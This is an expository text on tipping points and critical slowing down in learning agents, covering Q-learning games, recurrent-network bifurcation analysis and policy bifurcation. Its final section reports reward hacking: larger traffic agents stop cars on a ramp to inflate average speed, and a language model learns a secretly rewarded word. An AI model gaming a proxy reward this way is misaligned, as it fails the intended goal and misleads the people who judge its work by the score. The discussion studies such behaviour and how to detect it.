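In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q of how much reward each action brings. After taking action i and receiving the reward r, it updates

Q_i ← Q_i + α(r − Q_i)

where α is the learning rate. (In tasks with several successive decisions, the update also includes the estimated value of what comes later.) The agent must sometimes try actions that look worse, or it would never learn that they had improved. A common rule chooses action i with a probability proportional to exp(Q_i/T). The temperature T sets the amount of exploration: near zero the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and at very high T it chooses at random.

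Single updates are noisy because they depend on chance. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, remove the noise by letting the agent collect an unlimited number of experiences before each update. If the updates are also very small, learning becomes a smooth flow. Kianercy and Galstyan (2012), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the equation for two actions. Let x be the probability of action 1. The choice rule gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q₁ − Q₂)/T, and each estimate moves toward its action's average reward at the rate α. Combining the two, and measuring time in units of T/α, gives

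dx/dt = x(1 − x)[payoff difference − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The payoff difference pushes x toward the action with the higher payoff, and the logarithmic term pulls it back toward 1/2. If the payoffs are fixed, x has only one equilibrium, which moves smoothly with T. A tipping point requires payoffs that depend on behavior, as when two agents learn from each other.

### A coordination game, worked through

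Two agents choose at the same time. If both choose action 1, each receives 2. If both choose action 2, each receives 1. If they choose differently, both receive nothing. Suppose that they start alike and use the same temperature, so that x describes both. Action 1 then earns 2x on average and action 2 earns 1 − x, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[3x − 1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

At T = 0.20 the system has two stable states, one at x = 0.007, where both agents nearly always choose action 2, and one very close to x = 1. An unstable state at x = 0.266 separates them. Agents that have settled on action 2 stay there because neither gains by switching alone, even though both would get twice the reward if they both chose action 1.

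As T rises, the lower stable state and the unstable one approach each other. They merge where the bracket and its slope are both zero. The slope is zero when T = 3x(1 − x), and putting this into the bracket leaves

3x − 1 = 3x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x))

The solution is x ≈ 0.122 at T ≈ 0.321, where a saddle-node bifurcation occurs. Just above that temperature, the stable equilibrium near action 2 no longer exists, and x rises to about 0.998.

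The recovery rate at a stable state is r = T − 3x(1 − x). The last column of the table gives this rate per update, as a multiple of α.

| T | Stable state | Unstable state | Recovery rate r | Rate per update, r/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.266 | 0.178 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.062 | 0.185 | 0.124 | 0.41 |
| 0.31 | 0.078 | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| 0.32 | 0.107 | 0.137 | 0.034 | 0.10 |

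The rate r hardly changes between T = 0.20 and T = 0.25, but only because the unit of time depends on T. The recovery rate per update falls all the way to the threshold. It does not halve until T ≈ 0.297, four fifths of the way from 0.20 to the threshold, so most of the warning comes late, as in any saddle-node bifurcation.

If T then returns to 0.20, x stays close to 1, although it was 0.007 at this temperature before the jump. This is extreme hysteresis, because no change in T brings the agents back to their earlier state. The state in which they favor action 1 persists at every temperature, and only moves toward x = 1/2 as T grows without limit.

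The scale of the rewards is a hidden control parameter here, because only the ratio of payoffs to temperature affects where the resting places lie. Multiplying every reward by 0.6 at T = 0.20 has the same effect as raising T to 0.33, which is past the threshold. Rescaling the rewards during training may therefore tip the agents even if the exploration setting stays the same.

The slowing appears only in what the two agents do in common, so the choice of measurement matters too. If a disturbance moves the agents apart, the gap between them closes at the rate T + 3x(1 − x), which rises from 0.22 at T = 0.20 to 0.61 at T = 0.32. An observer who tracked only this gap would conclude that the agents were becoming more stable.

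### Which equilibrium exploration selects

Kianercy and Galstyan map the number of resting places for all two-player, two-action games. In symmetric games, the region with three resting places has two edges that meet at a cusp, and crossing either edge produces a saddle-node bifurcation. Raising T leads through the cusp only if both ways of matching have the same payoff. If both payoffs were 1.5, the two stable states would move toward each other and merge without a jump at x = 1/2 when T reached 0.75.

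The agents may also differ in temperature and payoffs. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that the outcome then depends on whether the agents' interests are aligned. If both prefer the same way of matching, the resting places form two separate surfaces. Enough exploration, even by one agent, removes the surface containing one of the equilibria. When exploration ends, the agents settle on the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, the one with the larger basin of attraction. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more against a partner who chooses at random.

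The risk-dominant equilibrium can be the worse one. In the version of the Stag Hunt that Leonardos and Piliouras use, two agents who both hunt stag receive 3 each, and two who both hunt hare receive 1.5 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting stag earns 1.5 on average and hunting hare earns 1.75. If both agents use the same temperature, the smooth equation gives a threshold of T ≈ 0.363, where the probability of hunting stag drops from about 0.82 to 0.02. After the temperature returns to zero, both agents earn half of what they earned before. Leonardos and Piliouras show that, for any factor, temporary exploration can raise the agents' long-run reward by at least that factor in some games and lower it by at least that factor in others.

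When the agents prefer different ways of matching, the rest points form one connected surface with two saddle-node edges, a shape consistent with a cusp. The agents may then return to where they started or end up at the other equilibrium, depending on when and how strongly each one explores, so the final temperatures alone are not enough to predict the outcome.

### Tipping the agents on purpose

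If exploration can move agents permanently, a designer may use it to move them out of a bad equilibrium. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) calls this a hysteresis mechanism. In its example, if both agents choose action 1, the first receives a payoff of 10 and the second 2. If both choose action 2, they receive 5 and 4. The agents start near action 2, with temperatures of about 1 and 2. Raising the first agent's temperature to 5 leaves only one equilibrium. After that temperature returns to 1, the first agent chooses action 1 with a probability of 0.997.

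The combined reward at the pure equilibria rises from 9 to 12, but the second agent's share falls from 4 to 2, so "better" refers only to the total. The method fails if both agents' payoffs make the worse equilibrium risk-dominant, as they do in the Stag Hunt.

Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, apply the idea to a population locked into a wasteful technology. A tax that scales down all payoffs equally has the same effect as a higher temperature. In their example, use of the wasteful technology falls from 69% just before the threshold to 15% just after it, and continues toward zero once the tax ends. They prove that bounded disturbances to the learning equation, even ones an adversary chooses, don't prevent the transition. A designer needs to know roughly where the threshold is, because a tax that doesn't reach it lets the population return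 to the wasteful technology.

### Slow learning near a basin boundary

Learning can also slow down when no bifurcation is near. *Multi-stability*, a computed example in Barfuss's learning-dynamics package pyCRLD, follows two agents that share a resource that can be prosperous or degraded. The game's parameters are fixed, and one agent always starts with a 0.95 probability of cooperating in the prosperous state. Only the other agent's starting probability varies. Both agents end in full defection if it is below about 0.16476 and in full cooperation if it is above that value.

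Learning took about ten times as long from a start almost exactly at this boundary as from one near full cooperation, and about four times as long as from one near full defection. This is called critical slowing down in the example, but no state is losing its stability. The boundary runs through an unstable state. Agents that start close to the boundary first move toward that state, stay near it for a while because the forces on them nearly cancel, and then move away to one side or the other.

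The worked game shows how slowness from starting near an unstable state differs from slowness near a bifurcation. At T = 0.20, a small distance from the unstable state at x = 0.266 grows at the rate 0.385. Starting ten times closer to that state therefore adds about 6 units of time before the agents settle, and starting a hundred times closer adds about 12. The recovery rate at the stable state is 0.178 wherever they start. A very slow training run may therefore mean that a slightly different start would have led to different behavior, not necessarily that the learned behavior is fragile. One can distinguish the two by disturbing the agents after they have settled. If the slowness came from the starting point, they will recover at the usual speed.

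### A penalty that stalls learning

In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) study a neural network simple enough to solve mathematically. This network, the student, is a perceptron, which has one layer of weights and makes a yes-or-no decision from many inputs. A second network with fixed weights, the teacher, defines the correct decisions. In each episode the student makes L decisions. It receives a reward η₁ if all are correct and a penalty η₂ otherwise, with the learning rate included in both numbers.

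With very many inputs, the randomness of individual episodes averages out. If the length of the student's weight vector is also held constant, one number describes the student: the overlap ρ with the teacher, which is 0 for unrelated weights and 1 for perfect alignment. The probability of one correct decision is P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. The equations that Patel and colleagues derive then reduce to

dρ/dt = [(η₁ + η₂)/√(2π)]·(1 − ρ²)·P^(L−1) − (ρ/2L)·[η₁²·P^L + η₂²·(1 − P^L)]

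The first term is the pull toward the teacher. The second is due to the random part of each update, which turns the weights in useless directions. Nearly every episode fails early in training, so the penalty increases both terms, but the second depends on its square. A small penalty therefore speeds up learning, but a large one adds more noise than information.

For L = 13 and η₁ = 1, the equation has a single stable state when the penalty is below about 0.25. Just above that value, a second, much worse stable state appears at ρ ≈ 0.15, where the student gets all 13 decisions right in fewer than one episode in 2,000. The good state still exists there, at ρ ≈ 0.96 with about 29% of episodes fully correct, and disappears only when the penalty reaches about 0.74. Between the two thresholds, a randomly initialized student will very probably end in the bad state.

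Patel and colleagues started students at ρ = 0 and measured the time they needed to reach 99% of their final overlap. As the penalty approached its critical value, this time grew as a power of the remaining distance. The students slowed because they had to pass the point where the bad state was about to appear, where the two terms nearly cancel, and not because they were recovering from a disturbance. The simplest saddle-node, dx/dt = m − x², slows in the same way just after its stable state disappears. For negative m, x takes π/√|m| to pass through, so the delay doubles when |m| shrinks to a quarter.

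Only someone who trains new students at several penalties and compares how long they take can use this warning. A student that has already learned sits at ρ ≈ 0.96, far from the stall, and would show no sign of the penalty passing 0.25, because its threshold is the one near 0.74. Two experimenters could therefore report very different critical penalties for the same task if one trained a new student at each penalty and the other continued with a trained one.

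The network experiments in the same work, on versions of the video games Bossfight and Pong, confirmed a different prediction, that lenient reward rules speed up early learning but reduce final accuracy. They did not test whether the slowing near a critical penalty occurs outside the model. Chance also matters in networks of finite size. In simulations with 900 inputs, some students jumped from the bad state to the good one.

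### Replacing the equations with actual learners

The smooth equation for the worked game assumes that the estimates for both actions move at the same rate. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken, and Kianercy and Galstyan note that estimates for rarely chosen actions then change slowly. Weighting each average update by the probability of its action leaves the threshold at T ≈ 0.321, but recovery then speeds up for most of the approach instead of slowing down. As a multiple of α, the slowest recovery rate rises from 0.007 at T = 0.20 to 0.019 at 0.25 and 0.032 at 0.30, then falls to 0.015 at 0.32. At T = 0.20 the agents try action 1 less than once in a hundred choices, so an error in its estimate lasts a long time. More exploration corrects such errors faster, which outweighs the loss of stability until T nears the threshold. To someone monitoring autocorrelation,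 the agents would appear to become safer until shortly before the jump.

Even if the agents update both estimates, the signal may be hard to measure. A small deviation shrinks by the factor 1 − αr/T at each update, and with independent noise this factor is also the lag-1 autocorrelation. For a step size of α = 0.1, it is 0.91 at T = 0.20 and 0.96 at T = 0.30. By the standard-error formula used for field data, it would take about 450 updates at each temperature for this difference to be twice its standard error. The step size does not change the threshold in this game, because the factor reaches 1 at the same temperature for every α.

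#### Sampled experience

Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, compared calculated thresholds with those of simulated Q-learners. In their game, players choose positions along a line and compete for resources spread over it. The control parameter is the players' reach, the distance over which a player can compete effectively. With a long reach, all players gather at the average position of the resources. Below a critical reach they split up. For N players this critical value is

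√((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × the standard deviation of the resources

The split is a pitchfork bifurcation. The shared position becomes unstable, and new positions move away from it gradually, so there is no initial jump.

| Players | Calculated threshold | Smooth learning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.188 | 0.169 |
| 6 | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.226 |

The Q-learners chose from a grid of positions, saw only their own position and sometimes explored at random. They still split into similar clusters, but at a reach 5–10% lower than the smooth learners, and the change was less sharp. Lovett and Fu think the grid probably stabilized the shared position, because players could not detect small advantages in moving away from it. As the reach is reduced, these learners therefore split slightly later than the calculation predicts. This is safer than splitting earlier, but the error could go the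 other way in other games.

#### Delays and finite steps

The match is looser in Itkin (2026), *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*. Agents gain from radical behavior, but an institution punishes it more often as it becomes more common. The control parameter is the delay Δ before the institution responds. In the smooth version, a small deviation u from equilibrium follows

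du/dt = −b·u(t − Δ)

where b measures the strength of the corrective response. The equilibrium loses stability when Δ reaches π/(2b). By then the correction arrives so late that it keeps overshooting, and steady oscillations begin. This is a Hopf bifurcation.

The recovery rate falls to zero at that threshold, but a short delay first raises it. According to the equation, the rate rises from b without delay to about 2.7b at Δ = 1/(2.718b), 23% of the way to the threshold, and then falls. An observer who began monitoring when the delay was zero would at first see recovery speed up as the delay grew, which wrongly suggests that the system is moving away from the threshold.

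Itkin then replaced continuous time with discrete steps. Unlike in the coordination game, the range of stable delays narrowed as the steps became larger, because a large step can overshoot even without a delay and adds to the delay's effect. A threshold calculated for infinitely small steps would therefore overestimate the range of stable delays.

In the full simulation, 240 Q-learners interacted on a network, with 50 runs at each delay. Itkin counted a run as a "runaway" if the share of radical agents rose above 40% in its second half. The runaway rate increased gradually:

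| Delay in steps | 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway runs | 10% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 62% | 72% |

These results support the prediction that delay destabilizes the population, but they do not show a sharp threshold. Even without delay, only 46% of the runs were stable. Simulation steps also have no fixed conversion to the time in the equation, so the runs cannot show whether the calculated value was right. Stability depended strongly on the learning rule. In a separate comparison, agents that reacted only to the latest alarm level were stable in every run without delay, but 96% of their runs became runaways once the delay reached 8 steps. Agents with a fixed policy never ran away. Two populations in the same environment can thus have very different tipping behavior, which a threshold derived from the environment alone would not capture.

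#### Deep networks

Larger agents replace the table of estimates with a neural network, so an update for one action can also change the estimates for others. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) compared both types in four standard two-player games. With small enough learning rates, the table-based Q-learners approximately followed the smooth flow. Deep Q-networks partly departed from it, even though they used the same temperature-based exploration. The networks' behavior moved in expanding cycles in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. In Chicken, it drifted toward defection.

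In Matching Pennies, the networks' behavior differs from that of smooth Q-learning in kind as well as degree. In a two-player, two-action game, smooth Q-learning with any amount of exploration must settle to a fixed point, so lasting cycles are impossible. Kianercy and Galstyan stated this result, and Yang and colleagues later proved it formally. A bifurcation diagram drawn from the smooth equation would therefore not include the behavior that the networks showed.

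Rudd-Jones and colleagues instead estimate the type of long-run behavior from training runs. They measure how quickly nearby trajectories diverge and how much of the space of behaviors a run fills. They varied the final exploration rate of deep Q-networks playing Matching Pennies, using a different exploration rule that picks a random action with a set probability. Runs settled at a fixed point when exploration ended completely. A small amount of remaining exploration produced cycles, and larger amounts made the motion less regular. This method can locate a change of regime without an equation for the learner, but it requires training agents on both sides of the change. The estimates also depend on how much early training one discards, and the method does not yet predict which algorithm will produce which behavior.

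## Finding bifurcations in a trained recurrent network

An agent with fixed weights can still tip through its memory or its environment. In a recurrent network, the memory is the activity of the units, which feeds back into the network at the next step. Let m be the memory, e the state of the environment and π the policy, which here acts on the memory. One step is then

m(next) = F(m, e), e(next) = T(e, π(m))

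where F is the network's update rule and T describes how the environment responds. Together, m and e form a single dynamical system. Anyone who knows F, π and T can in principle calculate where its stable states disappear, without running the agent up to the threshold.

### A neuron with two stable states

The smallest useful example is one neuron that receives its own output:

x(next) = tanh(2x + b)

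The function tanh keeps x between −1 and 1, the 2 is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself, and the constant input b is the control parameter. At b = 0 the neuron has stable states at x = −0.96 and x = 0.96, with an unstable one at 0. It can store one bit because it stays in whichever of the two stable states the last strong input put it in.

Each step multiplies a small disturbance by the slope of the update rule, which is 2(1 − x²) at a resting state. The low state disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation when this factor reaches 1, at x = −√½ ≈ −0.707. Putting that value into the equation gives b = √2 − ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.533. When b is just above this value, x climbs to about 0.99. Because the equation is symmetric, x falls back only when b drops below −0.533.

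| b | Low state | Unstable state | Factor per step | Steps until a disturbance is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 0.25 | −0.92 | −0.26 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 0.4 | −0.87 | −0.43 | 0.48 | 7 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.59 | 0.71 | 14 |
| 0.53 | −0.74 | −0.67 | 0.91 | 50 |

Under weak noise, this factor is again the lag-1 autocorrelation. With about 75 steps at each input, its rise between b = 0 and b = 0.4 would be twice the standard error. We can collect that many measurements from a running agent in seconds, far faster than from a lake.

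### Small networks in robots

Neurons of this kind can evolve in robot controllers. Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop*, used an evolutionary algorithm that added and removed neurons and connections, adjusted connection strengths, and favored networks small enough to analyze. One of the best controllers for a walking leg had a single sensor neuron, three motor neurons and four connections. One motor neuron had a connection to itself stronger than 1, which a tanh neuron needs in order to have two stable states. It tipped back and forth between these states as the leg swung, which helped make the steps slow and smooth.

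The calculated thresholds apply to inputs that change slowly. At normal walking speed, the neuron's two jumps lay much further apart than they would be in an extremely slow walk. Hülse and colleagues also built a sound filter from one neuron with a self-connection of 2.45 and a bias of −0.1. The calculation above puts its upward jump at an input of about 0.97 and its downward jump at −0.77. A tone that swings between −1 and 1 exceeds the upper threshold only briefly at each peak. Above about 300 Hz, the input fell again before the neuron could complete the jump, so the output stayed low even though the input had crossed the calculated threshold.

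Analyzing the network alone can also miss behavior that comes from the body. In another of their robots, a ring with five movable arms, the motor signals oscillated although the controllers had no internal connections that could produce oscillations. The motors lagged behind their commands, so the controllers kept correcting for positions that were already out of date.

*The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (Sándor, Jahn and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a simulated robot's controller, body and surroundings together. The robot is a barrel with one neuron, which senses the state of the body and controls an actuator. Steady rolling is a limit cycle, a repeating motion to which the robot returns after a small push. For some parameter values, rolling and rest are both stable, because the actuator works only if the barrel is already rolling and otherwise the robot stops. As the control parameters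 change, rolling generally ends at a fold bifurcation, where the stable rolling motion merges with an unstable one. In theory, the effect of a push on the rolling barrel should take more turns to fade as the parameters approach that point.

### Solving larger networks exactly

For networks with many tanh neurons, numerical searches give approximate resting states and may miss some of them. Networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, are easier to solve. A ReLU passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, studied networks of the form

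z(next) = A·z + W·relu(z) + h

where z lists the activities of the M units, A sets how much of its own activity each unit keeps, W holds the connections between units, and h holds constant inputs. If one knows which units are positive, the equation is linear and a resting state follows from ordinary algebra. But there are 2^M possible patterns of positive and negative units, more than a million for 20 units. Their algorithm, SCYFI, avoids trying them all:

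1. Pick a pattern at random.
2. Solve the linear equations for the point that would be at rest if the pattern were right.
3. Compare the signs of the solution with the pattern. If they agree, the resting state is real.
4. If they disagree, use the signs of the solution as the next pattern and solve again.
5. Restart from other random patterns to look for more resting states.

To find a cycle that repeats every k steps, the algorithm guesses k patterns at once. The eigenvalues of the linear equations then show whether each state is stable. The largest eigenvalue in absolute value is the factor by which the slowest-decaying disturbance shrinks per step.

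Two units that inhibit each other are enough to show the method at work:

z₁(next) = 0.5z₁ − relu(z₂) + h
z₂(next) = 0.5z₂ − relu(z₁) + 1

Let h = 1. If we assume that both units are negative, the solution is (2, 2), which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that both are positive gives (0.67, 0.67), which is consistent. This state is unstable because any difference between the units grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The two remaining sign patterns give stable states at (−2, 2) and (2, −2), so the network settles with one unit active and the other silent, like a simple decision.

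The state in which the second unit is active lies at (2h − 4, 2), where h is the input to the first unit. When h rises to 2, the first coordinate of this state reaches zero, where the ReLU has its corner. There it meets the unstable state and both vanish, which is called a border-collision bifurcation. The network then jumps to the state in which the first unit is active, and it does not jump back until h falls below 0.5.

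The recovery factor in the old state stays at exactly 0.5 until the collision. Under weak noise, neither variance nor autocorrelation rises, so an observer of the network's activity gets no warning from critical slowing down. Someone who has the weights can still predict the jump, because the distance between the stable and unstable states shrinks linearly, from 2.98 at h = 1 to 1.49 at h = 1.5 and 0.30 at h = 1.9. Other bifurcations in ReLU networks do involve slowing, so a monitor that relies on it would detect only some thresholds.

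Eisenmann and colleagues mapped bifurcations by running the algorithm on a fine grid of parameter values. If a state or cycle appears, disappears or changes stability from one grid point to the next, a bifurcation lies between them. For a two-unit network, the map matched the thresholds they derived by hand.

In their tests, the search time grew far more slowly than the number of patterns. They proved that this time grows at most linearly, but only under conditions that keep the combined strength of A and W, measured by their norms, below 1. Every step then brings any two states of the network closer together, so the network has only one stable state and cannot tip into another. For networks with several stable states, the speed has only been observed in tests, and a finite number of restarts can miss some of the states. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural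 data* (2024) offers a stronger guarantee for networks whose connections have low rank, meaning that the activity effectively moves in only a few directions. With N units and R directions, one can find all resting states by solving on the order of N^R small systems of equations. For 100 units and two directions, this is roughly 10,000 systems instead of 2^100.

### Sudden losses during training

Training changes the weights, so it can also move the network's running dynamics across a bifurcation. This is separate from a bifurcation of the learning process itself. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to change the weights, grows without limit at one type of bifurcation. A single unit with the update z(next) = az + h shows why. Its resting state is h/(1 − a), which grows without limit as a approaches 1. With h = 1, the resting state is 10 for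 a = 0.9 and 100 for a = 0.99. Each step multiplies a disturbance by the recovery factor a, so recovery does slow near this bifurcation.

They then trained a network with 272 parameters to reproduce the electrical activity of a rodent neuron. The error jumped several times during training. Using SCYFI, they traced one jump to this bifurcation. Shortly before the jump, the network's output resembled the recording, and at the jump its activity diverged. They also proved that generalized teacher forcing, which mixes the network's own state with one estimated from the data, prevents this type of bifurcation if the estimate is given enough weight. These networks reproduced recordings and chose no actions, so the results concern the mechanism rather than any agent's behavior.

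### Distance to the basin boundary

A network can be easy to knock out of a stable state even when that state is far from vanishing. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) computes the boundaries between basins of attraction. The algorithm starts at an unstable state on the boundary, near which the boundary is flat and can be computed from the eigenvectors. It places points on this flat piece, runs the network backward until they enter regions where a different set of units is active, fits the next piece of the boundary through them, and repeats. Running the network backward requires each state to have only one predecessor, which the researchers encourage with a penalty during training.

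They applied the method to a network of 15 units, six of them ReLUs, trained to choose between two options. Each option had its own stable state. These states were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so the network was about equally easy to dislodge from either choice. In a 25-unit model of a neuron, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary, and the repeated firing stayed at least 2.3 away.

Nobody has tested these distances as an early warning. They are promising because they can shrink even when the recovery rate does not, as in the two-unit example. They do not give the probability of tipping, which also depends on the strength and direction of the disturbances.

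### Attractor maps for policies without memory

A policy without memory reacts only to its current observation, but the environment's state still carries over from step to step. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, map where such an agent ends up by starting many runs from random positions and counting how many finish in each place. Places where many runs finish are attractors, and any outside the goal may be a trap. They also map how quickly runs from neighboring starting points separate. Ridges on this second map mark dividing lines, for example along a wall that the agent has learned to avoid.

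Two scores summarize the traps. The first is the sum of the peaks in the finish counts outside the goal, divided by the peak at the goal. The second weights each outside peak by the share of new runs started there that fail to reach the goal, which separates traps from places that agents pass through.

In a grid world with a U-shaped obstacle, both scores were 1.98 after 750 training episodes, so no run restarted from the outside peaks reached the goal. After 1,200 episodes the first score was still 1.23, but the second had dropped to 0.07. The traps largely opened up between these two checkpoints, which are too far apart to show whether the change was abrupt.

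Nasir and Zenati also examined ready-made policies for standard control tasks. They found no traps for a car that must build up momentum to leave a valley or for a pendulum that must balance upright. For a simulated lunar lander, both scores were 3.9, and they call the policy demonstrably unsafe. But the lander's state has eight dimensions, and they varied only its position, with speed, angle and leg contact set to zero. The map may therefore be of little use for judging the states the lander passes through in a normal descent.

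None of these experiments varied a control parameter, so they found attractors but no thresholds. One could, for example, repeat the map at increasing levels of wind in a simulator and note when a trap first appears. The method is less suited to proving a policy is safe. For the pendulum, it guarantees that two runs end within 0.05 of each other only if they start less than 0.00000003 apart.

### Policies that have to jump

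A memoryless policy can also behave very differently from almost identical starting points because the task requires it. For example, a vehicle heading for an obstacle in the middle of the road should pass on the left if it starts on the left, and on the right if it starts on the right. Neural network policies are usually continuous, so nearby states lead to similar actions. Somewhere between left and right, such a policy will steer straight ahead and hit the obstacle.

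Zou, Lyu and colleagues prove this in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the policy and the physics are continuous, the vehicle's path changes continuously with its starting position. A path on the left of the obstacle cannot change continuously into one on the right without crossing the obstacle. A continuous policy can remain safe by always passing on the same side, but the detour reduces its reward. If the possible starting positions surround the obstacle and the goal region has no hole, no continuous policy is safe for every starting position.

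Their alternative is a network that proposes several actions, each with a weight, and takes the one with the largest weight. The chosen action can then switch abruptly even though the weights change smoothly. In simulation, they started vehicles at the center of the road and one centimeter to either side. The new policy steered around the obstacle, while a standard continuous policy produced collisions. Both policies had looked safe in ordinary evaluation from a limited number of random starts, because the dangerous strip was narrow. A real robot moving at 0.3 meters per second showed the same difference when it started from the center.

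Zou and colleagues call the switch a policy bifurcation, but no stable state appears or vanishes. The control parameter is the starting position, and the jump occurs at the border between two basins. (The term has another meaning in Fox and Tishby (2015), *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, where the best policy changes form as attention is penalized less.) Each run starts afresh, so critical slowing down cannot help predict the switch. The gap between the two largest weights could, because it should shrink to zero as the starting position approaches the border.

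### Size, unknown environments and transformers

Exact methods have so far worked on small networks. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, earlier methods for tracing basin boundaries are effectively limited to about five dimensions. Their method extends this to 25, but in the worst case the computation it needs doubles with each additional ReLU, and it cannot fully describe fractal boundaries created by chaos. It also requires finding the relevant unstable states first. A policy with thousands of recurrent units is far larger than any network they tested.

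The environment is often a greater obstacle than the network. SCYFI treats inputs as constant or as part of a known system, whereas an agent's inputs depend on its own actions. Hülse and colleagues consider it impossible to formally describe everything relevant in a robot's interaction with the world. One can instead fit a network to recorded behavior and analyze that network. In a test on a standard model of chaotic weather, a network trained only on ordinary trajectories also reproduced the structure around them quite well. But thresholds found this way are those of the fitted model, which may differ from the agent's, and are least certain for conditions the recordings do not cover.

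Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, compute each new piece of text from all the text before it, so their state grows as the conversation continues. SCYFI solves for activities that return to the same values, but a transformer has no fixed list of activities that could do so. Formulas for a shift within a conversation therefore have to be derived another way.

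## Reward hacking that appears as the network grows

An agent learns from a measurable reward, which usually stands in for what the designer wants. Researchers call the measurable reward the proxy reward and the intended goal the true reward. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high proxy reward while failing the intended goal, like the cheating of Vaid's programming agents. An agent with a larger network may find better ways to raise the proxy reward, some of which lower the true reward. In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt examined how this happens as agents become more capable.

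### Four environments and nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulations of highway traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks on each proxy, varying the network size over two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly at some size, because the larger networks behaved in a qualitatively different way. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, in the loose sense common in machine learning.

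The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short average commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. An agent with a small neural network merges its car onto the highway, and the cars around it slow down to make room. An agent with a larger network stops its car on the ramp instead. Highway traffic then flows freely, which raises the average speed, but the cars stuck on the ramp make the average commute longer.

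An invented example shows how average speed, the proxy, can improve while the average commute gets longer. Suppose ten cars each have to cover one kilometer. If one of them merges and slows everyone to 20 meters per second, the average commute is 50 seconds. If that car waits on the ramp for ten minutes instead, the other nine can drive at 30 meters per second. The average speed during the wait is 27 meters per second, but the average commute, including the waiting car's own drive afterwards, is about 93 seconds. Blocking the ramp scores better on the proxy because a stopped car lowers the average speed by at most a tenth, however long it waits, even though every second of waiting lengthens its commute.

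Only the larger networks learned to brake on the ramp, perhaps because training reaches this strategy more easily in a larger network. The strategy is simple enough that a small network could probably represent it. But small changes toward it may lower the proxy, because a car that merges a little more hesitantly only delays the cars behind it. The gain comes when the car stops completely and the highway traffic has had time to speed up. A larger network can respond differently to more situations, which may give training more routes to the strategy. A plot of true reward against size cannot confirm this conjecture, because it does not separate the size at which a network can first represent a strategy from the size at which training usually finds it.

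### Why critical slowing down has little to act on

Each network size had its own training run, as with the CoinRun agents, so no single run approaches the threshold. One could disturb a trained network that merges and measure its recovery during further training, but this recovery would not necessarily slow as size increases, because merging can remain better than all its close variants while blocking becomes easier to reach.

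Even within one run, hacking can take off without any parameter crossing a threshold. Let p be the share of attempts that use an exploit, and k the rate at which training favors it. A simple model is

dp/dt = k·p(1 − p)

This has the same form as the earlier learning equation for two actions, without the exploration term. An agent with p = 0 never hacks, but that state is unstable whenever k is positive. An exploit with any nonzero starting frequency then grows from the first step, and its odds, p/(1 − p), increase by a factor of exp(kt) after time t. During the long quiet period, p is already growing but is still small.

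The same equation can produce an apparent threshold in network size. Suppose an exploit starts at 0.1% of attempts and training lasts 100 steps. The exploit's final share is 13% for k = 0.05, 52% for k = 0.07 and 89% for k = 0.09. If k increases smoothly with size, the trained agents' behavior will seem to change suddenly at a particular size. With longer training, the change would appear at a smaller size.

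Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that can test this model. The company trained a language model with about one billion weights to write stories and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each row of the table is a separate run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
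| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

If we fit k to "midnight", the equation correctly gives 11 steps for "forgotten" but gives 25 for "copper", which is too few. This is probably because each step used only 128 attempts. At a frequency of 0.31%, about two batches in three contain no "copper", and training cannot reinforce a word that does not appear. Rarity therefore delayed the exploit by more than the smooth equation predicts, but did not prevent it.

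Prime Intellect also tracked the variance of the hidden reward among attempts at the same task. In every run that led to hacking, this variance peaked within two steps of the takeoff, so the peak gives essentially no advance warning. This timing is unsurprising, because the variance of a yes-or-no quantity is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, and this is largest at p = 1/2.

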